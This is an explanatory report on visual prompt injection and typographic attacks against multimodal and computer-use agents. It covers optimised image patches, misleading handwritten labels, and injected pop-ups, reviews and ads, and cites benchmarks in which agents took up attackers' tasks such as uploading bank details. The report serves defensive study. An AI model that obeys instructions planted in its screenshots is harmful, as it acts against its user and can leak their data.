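# Prompt injection through small image regions in multimodal agents

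## How an agent turns a screenshot into an action

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in images as well as text and acts through clicks, keystrokes, commands or a robot body. Most agents that researchers have attacked operate a computer. The user types a task, software takes screenshots, and a vision-language model (VLM) chooses each action. A VLM takes images and text as input and produces text.

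An agent that works from screenshots constantly sees material its user did not write, such as web pages, advertisements, emails and other people's files. In a visual prompt injection, a third party places something in that material that makes the model follow the third party's instruction instead of the user's. It may be a line of text, a QR code or a pattern of pixels found by optimisation, and it often takes up only a small part of the screenshot. A small part can be enough because of how the agent turns a screenshot into an action.

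### One step of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting Claude models control a desktop, describes a cycle that starts when the developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more actions in a fixed format, for example a click at a pair of coordinates. The application carries them out in order, inside a sandboxed environment, and returns the results, usually with a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes much the same cycle in five steps. In both designs the model only outputs text, which ordinary software converts into mouse and keyboard events.

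Agents can also work from data other than pixels. *Tactile* (2026) proposes giving them the descriptions of buttons and fields that operating systems already keep for accessibility. It still calls screenshot-first control the dominant design for many computer-use agents, and uses the accessibility data to supplement vision rather than replace it.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the stages of a single pass through the cycle. First the agent captures the screen as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. Some agents then run a screen parser, a separate program that finds buttons, text and pictures, draws numbered boxes over them and writes a text description of each box. For most agents, the software must next resize the screenshot to fit the model's input. Because of this resizing, the software has to convert the model's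 coordinates back into desktop pixels before it can click, as *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agent speed, notes. Resizing also matters to an attacker, who controls pixels on the original screen but not the shrunken copy that reaches the model.

The resized image goes to the vision encoder, the part of the VLM that turns an image into vectors. Many encoders are CLIP-type models, trained to match images with captions. The encoder divides the image into small squares and produces a vector, called an image token, for each one. Text is converted in a similar way, with one token for each word or word fragment.

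The model's input then consists of the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a record of earlier steps, the screen parser's text if there is any, and the screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues describe the agent as turning these parts into tokens and joining them end to end. The VLM generates its output from this sequence one token at a time. The output typically includes some reasoning about the screen, a plan and the next action, though some prompts limit it further. *DeskForge* (2026), for example, uses a prompt for several models that requires the next action as a line of code and forbids commentary.

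Last comes the action parser, which looks in the output for commands in a permitted format and passes them on for execution. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the whole step as three functions:

- y = M(I, b, h): the model M takes the screenshot I, the user's task b and the history h, and produces text y.
- a = P(y): the action parser P extracts an action a from that text.
- E′ = T(E, a): carrying out the action changes the computer from state E to state E′.

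For an attack to succeed, the altered part of I must therefore change the text, the text must fit the parser's format, and the resulting action must work on the machine in its current state.

### How much of the input a small region fills

A CLIP-type encoder commonly takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide. Each side holds 336 / 14 = 24 squares, so the image becomes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The region an attacker controls is usually called the patch. A patch of 84 by 84 pixels whose edges line up with the grid covers 6 × 6 = 36 squares, or 6.25% of the image tokens. If the same patch is misaligned with the grid in both directions, it touches 7 × 7 = 49 squares, or 8.5%, but fills only 25 of them completely.

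On a real desktop, a small region takes up a smaller share of the image tokens. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, current Claude models use one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes 2,691 tokens. A region of 84 by 84 pixels that aligns with the grid fills nine of them, or about 0.3%. Models on Anthropic's standard tier shrink the screenshot first and use 1,560 tokens. OpenAI's recent models use squares 32 pixels wide, so the same screenshot takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 squares.

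It would be natural to expect a third of one percent of the input to have about that much say in the output. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, do not work that way. Their attention heads, the units that move information from some tokens to others, give every available token a score and turn the scores into weights with an exponential function. In the 576-token example, and leaving the text tokens aside, equal scores would give the attacker's 36 tokens 6.25% of the weight. If each of the 36 scored 3 points higher than the rest, each would weigh e³, or about 20 times, as much as any other token, and together they would hold 57%:

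36 × 20.1 / (36 × 20.1 + 540) ≈ 0.57

The calculation only illustrates that attention weight depends on score, regardless of area. A real model has many attention heads in many layers, and researchers dispute the separate question of whether attention weights show what an output depended on.

Two other features of the system can increase a small patch's influence on the action. The encoder mixes information between squares before passing it to the language model, so tokens for untouched parts of the screen can carry traces of the patch. The output is also short, with only a handful of tokens for a click. The model chooses each token based on the previous ones, so a change to an early token can change all the later ones.

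Agents need to read small regions of the screen for ordinary work, so developers can't simply remove this ability. A single ticked box or a short error message in a corner of the window may show whether a task has succeeded. Anthropic gives Claude a zoom action, which returns a chosen part of the screen at full resolution, scaled to fit the usual screenshot dimensions. A region that took up very little of the original screenshot may then fill most of the zoomed image.

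### One sequence without an enforced boundary

An influential region would matter less if the model could reliably treat its content as information rather than as instructions. Older software can often make this separation. In SQL, the language of database queries, a parameterised query fixes in advance which part of the input is data, and the database engine never runs that part as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have nothing equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no separate internal channel for instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

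Developers label the parts of a prompt with special markers, or role tags, that show which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and they train models to give the first two more authority than the third. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far these tags govern what happens inside a model. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed. Text written like a user's message but tagged as tool output still registered mostly as user text.

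The measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is good evidence that tags are a weak barrier, although the experiments used text, not images.

Screenshots probably make the labelling problem worse. A single screenshot may contain the user's own document, a genuine dialog box from the operating system and a stranger's advertisement. A tag can mark the whole image as tool output, but it doesn't identify the source of each part. Nor can the model be told to ignore the screenshot, because it needs the screenshot to do its work.

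Vendors respond with rules and filters. OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots and page content as untrusted and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist injections and runs classifiers on the screenshots returned by the computer, but it still warns that instructions on webpages or in images might override the user's. These measures can make attacks fail more often, but they do not limit which parts of the input sequence can act as commands.

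### The attacker

Security researchers distinguish two forms of prompt injection by who carries out the attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, such as a user trying to get around a chatbot's safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants content in a resource that the model will later process. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, that the user is often the victim of the indirect form. A job applicant who hides an instruction to the recruiter's screening software in a CV is attempting indirect injection, and so is anyone who attacks an agent through a picture on its screen.

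From here on, "attacker" means one of this second kind, who controls one region of a page, a file or a physical scene, such as an image in a social media post, an advertisement, a picture in a PDF or a sign in front of a robot's camera. Liu and colleagues specify that such an attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the model's weights, the action parser or the software that carries out the actions. The attack has to work through the ordinary route from screenshot to action. These limits are realistic because anyone can buy an advertisement or post a picture, and someone who could already rewrite the system prompt would have little need to use an image.

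Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and can therefore calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. Optimised attacks such as malicious image patches, which are screen regions with subtly altered pixels, depend on these calculations. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but can still use plain written instructions, which don't require access to the weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and consider white-box analysis mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. That holds for a commercial model whose weights stay on the company's servers, but if a developer has published the weights, every attacker has white-box access.

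An attack transfers when it works on a model, screen or prompt it was not made for. An attacker without the target's weights can craft an attack on a substitute model and try it on the target. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies which found that different models learn overlapping decision boundaries, which helps attacks transfer. The attacker usually does not know what the user has asked the agent to do or what else is on the screen, so even a patch made for the target model has to work with requests and layouts the attacker never tried.

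### What an attack success rate measures

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reached its stated goal. This rate means little unless the reader knows the goal, as Liu and colleagues show by scoring the same attack at three points in the loop. They placed optimised patches on web pages they controlled and ran five open agents on harmless tasks, with 120 cases per agent. The first score counts cases in which the model produced the attacker's target text, the second counts cases in which the parser recognised the target action, and the third counts cases in which the computer changed as the attacker intended, for example because the agent had copied a private file.

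| Model behind the agent | Target text | Parsed action | Changed computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The same runs give 84.5% by one measure and 20.3% by the other, so reporting only one figure could alarm or reassure readers. UI-TARS-1.5-7B looks most vulnerable by the first measure but never completed the attack. Its failed runs typically ended in misplaced clicks or repeated interface actions. These errors protected users only by luck, and a more capable agent built on an equally susceptible model might well complete the attack.

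The average also obscures differences between models, since Qwen3.5-4B alone accounted for 67 of the 122 cases in which the computer changed. Liu and colleagues optimised each patch on the model they then attacked, so these are all white-box figures. They don't show how often a patch would work against a model whose weights the attacker had never seen.

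## Text in a scene that misleads the model about what it sees

In a typographic attack, text in an image makes a model misreport what the image shows. For example, someone puts a note reading "taxi" next to a clock, and the model answers that the picture shows a taxi. The attacker can write the note by hand and doesn't need the model's weights or any optimisation.

### A false description without a command

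Suppose a user asks question q about image x, and the right answer is y. The attacker adds text to produce a new image x′, and y is still the right answer. The attack succeeds if the model M answers correctly without the text and wrongly with it:

M(x, q) = y, but M(x′, q) ≠ y

The text must also mislead the model through its meaning, so a sticker that only covers the object does not count. It must describe something falsely rather than give an order.

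This last condition separates typographic attacks from visual prompt injection. In a typographic attack, the model misreads something in the scene but continues with the user's task, whereas an injection replaces that task with the attacker's. A defense that compares the agent's actions with the user's request might therefore catch an injected task but miss a robot that fetches the wrong object.

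In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the model's safety training would normally prevent. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) also uses the term "typographic", but for harmful requests that a user submits as pictures of text, so its success rates don't measure how often text misleads a model about what it sees. Ordinary misreading, such as taking a 3 for an 8, is different too, because the model transcribes the text wrongly. A model that calls a clock labelled "taxi" a taxi has probably read the word correctly and then treated it as the name of the object.

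Whether misleading text counts as a typographic attack can depend on what the user asks. If someone swaps the price tags on a pair of shoes and a shopping agent reports the wrong price, that is ordinary fraud. A person would make the same mistake, since the tag is the proper evidence for the price and nothing else in the picture contradicts it. But if the user asks what the object is and the tag changes the model's answer, the same tag is a typographic attack. In a similar case, OpenAI found that dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make its CLIP model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

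When a wrong label misleads a model, a workable way to judge whether the model is at fault is to ask whether a careful person looking at the same image would still answer correctly. If a clear bottle of dark cooking oil is labeled "water" and the model answers "water" because of the label, it has ignored visible evidence. The same label on an opaque bottle would mislead anyone, because it is the only evidence of what's inside.

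A sign saying "stop" can act on a driving system as a false description or as an instruction, and its wording alone does not determine which. If the system reports a traffic sign where there is only a sheet of paper with the word on it, the text has acted as a false description. A system that recognises the sheet of paper and brakes anyway has followed a stranger's instruction, as robots do when signs command them. The car stops in both cases, so an experimenter would have to ask the model what it sees to tell which happened. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) includes "no left turn" among its attack phrases. The phrase counts as a typographic attack there because the model's only task is to name what the picture shows.

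### The 2021 finding

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the web. Alec Radford, who developed it, was the first to notice that it was learning to read text in pictures. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, then examined its individual units. Some units responded to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. One responded to images of spiders, Spider-Man in costume and the word "spider".

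If a word and the thing it names activate the same unit, handwriting alone might fool the model. The researchers tested this by putting wrong labels on everyday items, which often changed the classification. In one example, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, the model classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

Goh and colleagues tested such attacks by digitally adding text to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's top answer to the attacker's class. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so this figure is close to the maximum. Even among these selected attacks, the success rate ranged from 95% when the target was a waste container to 36% when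 it was a piggy bank.

The effect of misleading text on CLIP has been compared to the Stroop effect in people, who are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP cannot take longer over a hard example, and it had a very high error rate on the Stroop test.

### Why captions tie words to things

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Training increases the cosine similarity between an image vector v and the vector t of its own caption, and reduces it for captions that belong to other images:

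sim(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

To classify a picture, software compares its vector with the vectors of several possible labels and picks the most similar one.

This procedure doesn't check whether the similarity came from the shape of an object or from a word printed on it. On the web, the caption of a book cover, a shop front or a cereal box is likely to repeat words that appear in the picture, so reading those words is an efficient way to find the right caption. Goh and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that a text encoder naturally learns abstract topics, so the image encoder has to learn visual counterparts to match them.

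CLIP also reduces the whole picture to a single vector before the comparison, which discards information about where things were. In a simplified case, "apple" and "iPod" are two perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the vector of the labelled apple is 0.6 along the first and 0.8 along the second, its similarity is 0.6 to "apple" and 0.8 to "iPod". The classifier outputs "iPod", even though the evidence for an apple is still there. The vector does not record that one part came from a fruit and the other from a piece of paper. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that irrelevant text biases CLIP towards the meaning of words and away from what the picture shows.

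A VLM usually receives many image tokens from its encoder instead of one summary vector, so it has a better chance of distinguishing the note from the object. However, it still depends on features that the encoder learned from captions.

### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

SCAM shows that the weakness extends well beyond CLIP, although OpenAI considered it peculiar to that model, according to The Decoder's report at the time. Nine contributors took 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. Westerhoff and colleagues also made a control version of each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note, and a third version by putting the word back in a digital typeface. Because the control also contains the note, any difference in accuracy comes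 from the writing.

Westerhoff and colleagues first tested 99 encoders of the CLIP type and related designs. Each encoder had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Handwriting reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital text by 36. Digital text therefore seems to exaggerate the problem for encoders, although they conclude that it is a reliable stand-in for handwriting. For encoders that scored above 90% on the control pictures, an average of 154 images caused errors only with digital text, and 18 only with handwriting.

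The figure of 26 points is widely quoted, and it is easy to misapply to chatbots and agents. It describes encoders on their own. For complete VLMs, the researchers posed the same choice as a multiple-choice question, and the results varied enormously:

| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, handwritten word | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (encoder only) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
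| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the encoder in the first row did considerably worse than chance. All three LLaVA models use that encoder, yet the 34B version answered correctly 85% of the time, so information about the object survived the encoder and a stronger language model could use it. Larger models did not always do better, since the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA. A preliminary attempt to give LLaVA a more robust encoder did not clearly help.

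The two-way choice is also somewhat artificial because it never includes "a clock with a note beside it", which is how a person might describe the picture. A model can therefore be marked wrong even if its free description would have included both.

SCAM gives some support to the caption explanation. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one encoder design that differed in their training data. A version trained on a general pool of web images scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes. Another version, trained on image-caption pairs from that pool that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches, scored 71.2%. The two did almost equally well on the control pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on the CLIP model's susceptibility. A plausible reason is that pictures containing the words of their own captions score well as matches, so the filter kept many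 of the examples that teach an encoder to rely on text.

### Stronger models and better-chosen text

A single unrelated word on a sticky note is a fairly crude attack, and some attacks instead use text that suits the scene. SceneTAP (Cao et al., 2025) uses a language model to plan such misleading text. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that SceneTAP's results look natural to people and misled state-of-the-art models, including in physical environments. In a benchmark by Qraitem and colleagues, a VLM writes misleading text to fit each image.

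Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, ran four VLMs on all three kinds of attack. Accuracy without any defence was as follows:

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Text written by a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

Every model did worse on text that fitted the image. Some of the errors may be due to harder questions, because Lu and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for each benchmark's clean images. But when they replaced the suspicious text with irrelevant words, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by 5.6 points on SceneTAP and by 21.9 points on the text written by a VLM, so the attack probably caused at least that much of the shortfall. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on SCAM and still be easy to mislead.

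GPT-4.1-mini dates from 2025, and none of these results covers the flagship models of late 2026. The pattern in SCAM suggests that an unrelated word on a note would rarely mislead newer models. It is much less clear how well they would resist text written to suit the image and the question.

### Why better reading is not enough

Encoders appear to become vulnerable to misleading text as they learn to read. The model-by-model results in *SCAM* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, include one encoder design trained at two scales on data from the same project. The smaller model scored 90% on the control pictures, and the handwritten words did not lower its score, probably because it had not learned to read well enough to be misled. The larger model, trained on about a hundred times as many examples, scored 99% on the control pictures but 79% with the handwritten words.

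Lu and colleagues edited the attack text in 600 images and tested two VLMs. Average accuracy was 88.9% on the clean images and 57.1% under attack. Changing the appearance of the text, such as by blurring it slightly or using a different typeface, raised accuracy under attack to 64.6%. Altering or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, recovering about 93% of the loss. The comparison shows that the models' errors came mostly from what the words meant. It does not show that legibility is irrelevant, because the appearance changes were mild enough to leave the words readable.

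In a further experiment with 1,810 images, a word's influence depended mainly on whether it was a possible answer to the user's question. If the question was about the colour of a cloth, for example, the name of a wrong colour would mislead the model more than an unrelated noun. More accurate reading doesn't help, because the model has already read the word correctly. The model has to judge what the word is evidence of, and it can't ignore all text, since many questions are about prices, street names or the contents of a form.

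The ability to read text does not in itself make a model easier to mislead, though. Westerhoff and colleagues found that VLMs with larger language models were both more robust on SCAM and better at tests of text understanding. Those models were presumably better at weighing the text against the rest of the picture.

Current models also read text in images differently from people. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash et al., 2026) used 300 images that each contained two superimposed texts, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten human participants with no time limit read both texts completely in 96% of the images. All six models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text well, but none read the shaded text in more than 1% of the images, even when the prompt explained that it was there and how to look for it.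 The models often invented a second phrase unrelated to the real one.

When the researchers shrank the images until the thin outlines disappeared, the models transcribed the shaded text correctly in at least 93.7% of cases. The models could therefore read shaded letters, but something about the combination of the two layers made them miss one.

The study is relevant to oversight because a person who checks an image for misleading text may see words that the model does not report, and a test at one resolution may not predict what the model will read at another. However, the study covers only one style of lettering, and its images are not typographic attacks because they contain no object for the text to misdescribe.

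### A robot that carries off the wrong object

In a chatbot, a typographic attack produces a wrong answer. Iranmanesh and Liu studied what happens when a household robot acts on the error. Their simulated robot had to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to another place and put it down. The attacker's sticker showed only the name of that object. It falsely described whatever it was attached to, but gave no instruction.

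The standard version of this agent uses an object detector that does not respond to written words, so the attack could not have worked on it. Iranmanesh and Liu therefore added a CLIP encoder to make the final decision on whether an object was the target. They argue that this setup represents other robots that rely on CLIP-type encoders, and they confirmed that stickers could also mislead an existing navigation agent built on CLIP.

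The agent was not very capable to begin with. In 1,199 test episodes, it completed the task in 10 and failed only at the final placement in another 49. The researchers used only these 59 episodes because in the others they could not have separated the sticker's effect from the agent's ordinary failures. The agent picked up something other than the target in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). In 37 cases it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife standing in front of the sticker.

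The rate is a poor guide to household robots in general because it comes from one modified agent, and the researchers placed the stickers where the robot was likely to see them before it saw the real object. They attribute the attack's failure in 19 episodes to viewing angles and obstructions that kept the robot from seeing the text clearly.

The study is more informative about how an error spreads. Once CLIP had identified the sticker as the target, the software wrote that label into a three-dimensional map of the home, and the robot planned from the map without checking again. In several episodes, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back to pick it up. Iranmanesh and Liu say a stricter threshold for recognising the target would not have solved the problem, because the sticker and the real object received similar scores. They propose that the robot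 confirm a label from several viewpoints before storing it, and look again just before it grasps anything.

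## Instructions placed on the screen: visible text, hidden text and QR codes

The stickers in Iranmanesh and Liu's experiment misled a robot about which object it had found, but the robot was still working on its user's task. A visual prompt injection gives the agent a different task. For example, a shopper asks an agent to find reviews that mention a product's battery life, but one review contains an instruction to add the product to the cart, and the agent follows it.

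Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, define the attack in terms of two tasks. The user asks for a benign task, T_benign, and something the attacker has put on the page conveys a malicious task, T_mal, that the user's request does not imply:

T_mal ⊈ T_benign

The attack works if the agent takes up T_mal anyway. An agent can't just ignore every instruction on the screen, because it needs some of them to do the user's task, such as directions on a web form about which boxes to fill in or prompts in an installer about what to click next. It has to follow the instructions that serve the user's task and refuse the rest.

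Instructions placed on the screen differ in whether the user can read them. A user who is watching can read a pop-up or a chat message and could step in. Other text reaches the model without the user seeing it, because it is too faint to notice or appears only after the software resizes the image. Users can see a QR code but need a machine to read it.

The VLM may read the words on the screen directly from the image tokens, or another program may first turn them into ordinary text. A filter that checks text might catch the instruction after this conversion, but it has nothing to check when the VLM reads the image tokens.

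### Pop-ups, emails and chat messages

VPI-Bench has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. The attacker's text appears in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message on the other two. The user asks for something harmless, such as buying the cheapest pair of glasses, while the attacker wants the agent to do something malicious, such as finding a file of bank details and uploading it. Cao and colleagues counted how often each agent attempted the malicious task and how often it completed it. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

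The researchers tested computer-use agents and browser agents. The computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's framework, worked from screenshots and could access files and a command line. The browser agents ran on the open-source framework Browser-Use and could act only on web pages. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
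|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
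| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

The browser agents look far worse on the first three sites, and Cao and colleagues take the gap as a sign that Anthropic's defences partly work. But the comparison is confounded, because the attacker's text was in each page's HTML as well as on the screen, and the browser agents could read the HTML. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, attempted the malicious task in every case on Amazon, Booking and the BBC, so its results can't measure an attack through images. It is unclear how much the on-screen text contributed to the other browser results. The two types of agent also faced different cases, roughly 219 for computer use and 87 for browsers.

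The two computer-use rows are better evidence about screenshots. Sonnet 3.5 almost always resisted pop-ups but followed the instructions in about half of the messages. It explicitly recognised the attack in about two thirds of cases on Booking and the BBC, but neither Claude model did so in more than 16% of cases on email. This is probably because a pop-up demand for access to local files looks out of place on a news site, whereas emails and chat messages often contain requests that the recipient should act on.

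A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Cao and colleagues gave a Gemini 2.5 Pro browser agent the same kind of malicious email with two different user requests. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when the user had asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something fits the user's request. The experiment tested only one model on one platform, but it suggests that the wording of a user's request can matter as much as the choice of model.

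Changing the position of the malicious message had no consistent effect. Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable when the message appeared in its first screenshot, while Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable when it appeared later.

The researchers also added a warning about such attacks to the system prompts of four agents. Attack success rates fell for some combinations of agent and platform and rose for others, with no significant effect overall. This result would be expected if models rely heavily on style to identify who is speaking, as Ye and colleagues found for text, because a warning only helps if the model recognises the attack it was warned about.

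All of these models are at least a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The difference between pop-ups and messages seems likely to persist, because it comes from the tasks people give to agents.

### Reviews and posts on a phone

A pop-up is an unusually conspicuous place for an injected instruction. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the attacker's words where an app's users normally write, such as reviews, comments, messages and profile pages. Anyone with an account can post there, so the attacker needs no special access.

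They started from 96 screenshots of ten mobile apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok, and produced 1,111 altered versions in which the added text matched the style of the app. Each version had one of eleven attack intents, such as getting the agent to wait, follow an account or enable a permission. An attack counted as successful if the agent's next action was the one the attacker wanted and not the one the user's goal called for. All five models tested were vulnerable, at similar rates:

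| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.0% |

Success depended more on the app than on the model. The average ranged from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, which Guo and colleagues attribute to how much of the screen shows user-written content. Success depended most on what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Text telling the agent to wait, swipe or open an external link worked in up to 88% of cases. Text that tried to redirect the agent to another item, account or permission worked in 17% to 26%, and getting the agent to go back or hold down a button was harder still. An overall rate near 27% therefore combines nuisances, such as time wasted waiting, with serious harms, such as enabling a permission that may expose the user's data.

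Many of these texts are closer to the procedural guidance that apps display all the time than to orders. The researchers rejected drafts that read as explicit commands because those would look odd in a comment section. Including such guidance stretches the idea of an instruction, but the attacker's text still gives the agent something to do that the user did not ask for, so it belongs with visual prompt injection. A filter for commanding language would miss many of these texts.

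Guo and colleagues also tested whether more natural-looking examples worked better, but found practically no correlation (−0.03) between an example's realism score and the share of the five models it fooled. They conclude that a filter for odd-looking content would not selectively remove the effective attacks.

The finding is plausible, since there is no particular reason a comment's typeface should affect how a model responds to it. However, the realism scores were noisy. They came from a language model whose ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.29), and the three human raters hardly agreed with one another. Such noise can hide a moderate relationship. The researchers had also removed the worst-looking examples beforehand, which left less variation to measure. The study provides fairly strong evidence that an attack can work without looking polished, but weaker evidence that appearance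 makes no difference.

Guo and colleagues also did not report how often the agents chose wrongly on the unaltered screenshots, so some of the attack's apparent successes may be ordinary mistakes. Each user goal was deliberately written so that an area under the attacker's control could plausibly compete with the right target. Each trial consisted of one screenshot and one action, so it is unknown how many agents would have noticed the error at the next step and gone back.

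### Plain text in an advertising slot

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with another 2026 study by different researchers, examined web agents facing an attacker who controls only one advertising slot or product picture. The region measured about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot. The study's own attack uses an ordinary-looking picture with no readable text, optimised with full access to the model's weights. For comparison, the study also tested plain instructions in the same region, and pop-ups, so its results also cover visible text.

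The tests ran two agents on 163 tasks from 137 websites. SeeAct describes its next action in words, then matches the description to an element of the page. OpenClaw predicts the action in a single stage. The figures below are percentages of tasks in which the attack got through every stage.

| Agent and model | Plain instruction | Instruction to disregard context | Pop-up | Optimised picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
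| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 90.4 |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 11B | 8.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 70.2 |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 Multimodal | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 97.2 |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.0 | 27.0 | 9.8 | 95.6 |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.7 | 44.2 | 25.2 | 98.5 |

On SeeAct, the text and pop-up attacks changed the agent's description of its next action in 15% to 36% of tasks, but most of these attempts failed at the matching stage. Liu and colleagues found the same gradual drop-off between producing the target text and changing the computer. The same Qwen model was easier to hijack in OpenClaw, which has no separate matching stage.

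The last column does not show how dangerous small regions are in general. For each task, Dai and colleagues computed a picture against the same model they then attacked, which took about an hour on average for LLaVA. Written text requires neither the model's weights nor this computation. The text attacks were also baselines that the new method was meant to beat, so there was little reason to make them as strong as possible.

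Users may not notice visible malicious instructions, because someone who has handed a task to an agent is often not looking at the screen. This weakens the fairly common view that visible text is a minor problem. In a user study by Dai and colleagues, 30 participants saw pairs of screenshots and chose which one looked malicious. They picked the one with the plain instruction over the optimised picture in 54 of 60 comparisons, and the one with the instruction to disregard context in 59 of 60. But these participants knew they were looking for an attack and had nothing else to do.

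### Pop-ups and fine print

Pop-ups were much more effective in the study that introduced them as an attack on agents, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2025). Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to two standard test environments for agents, and the agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help much.

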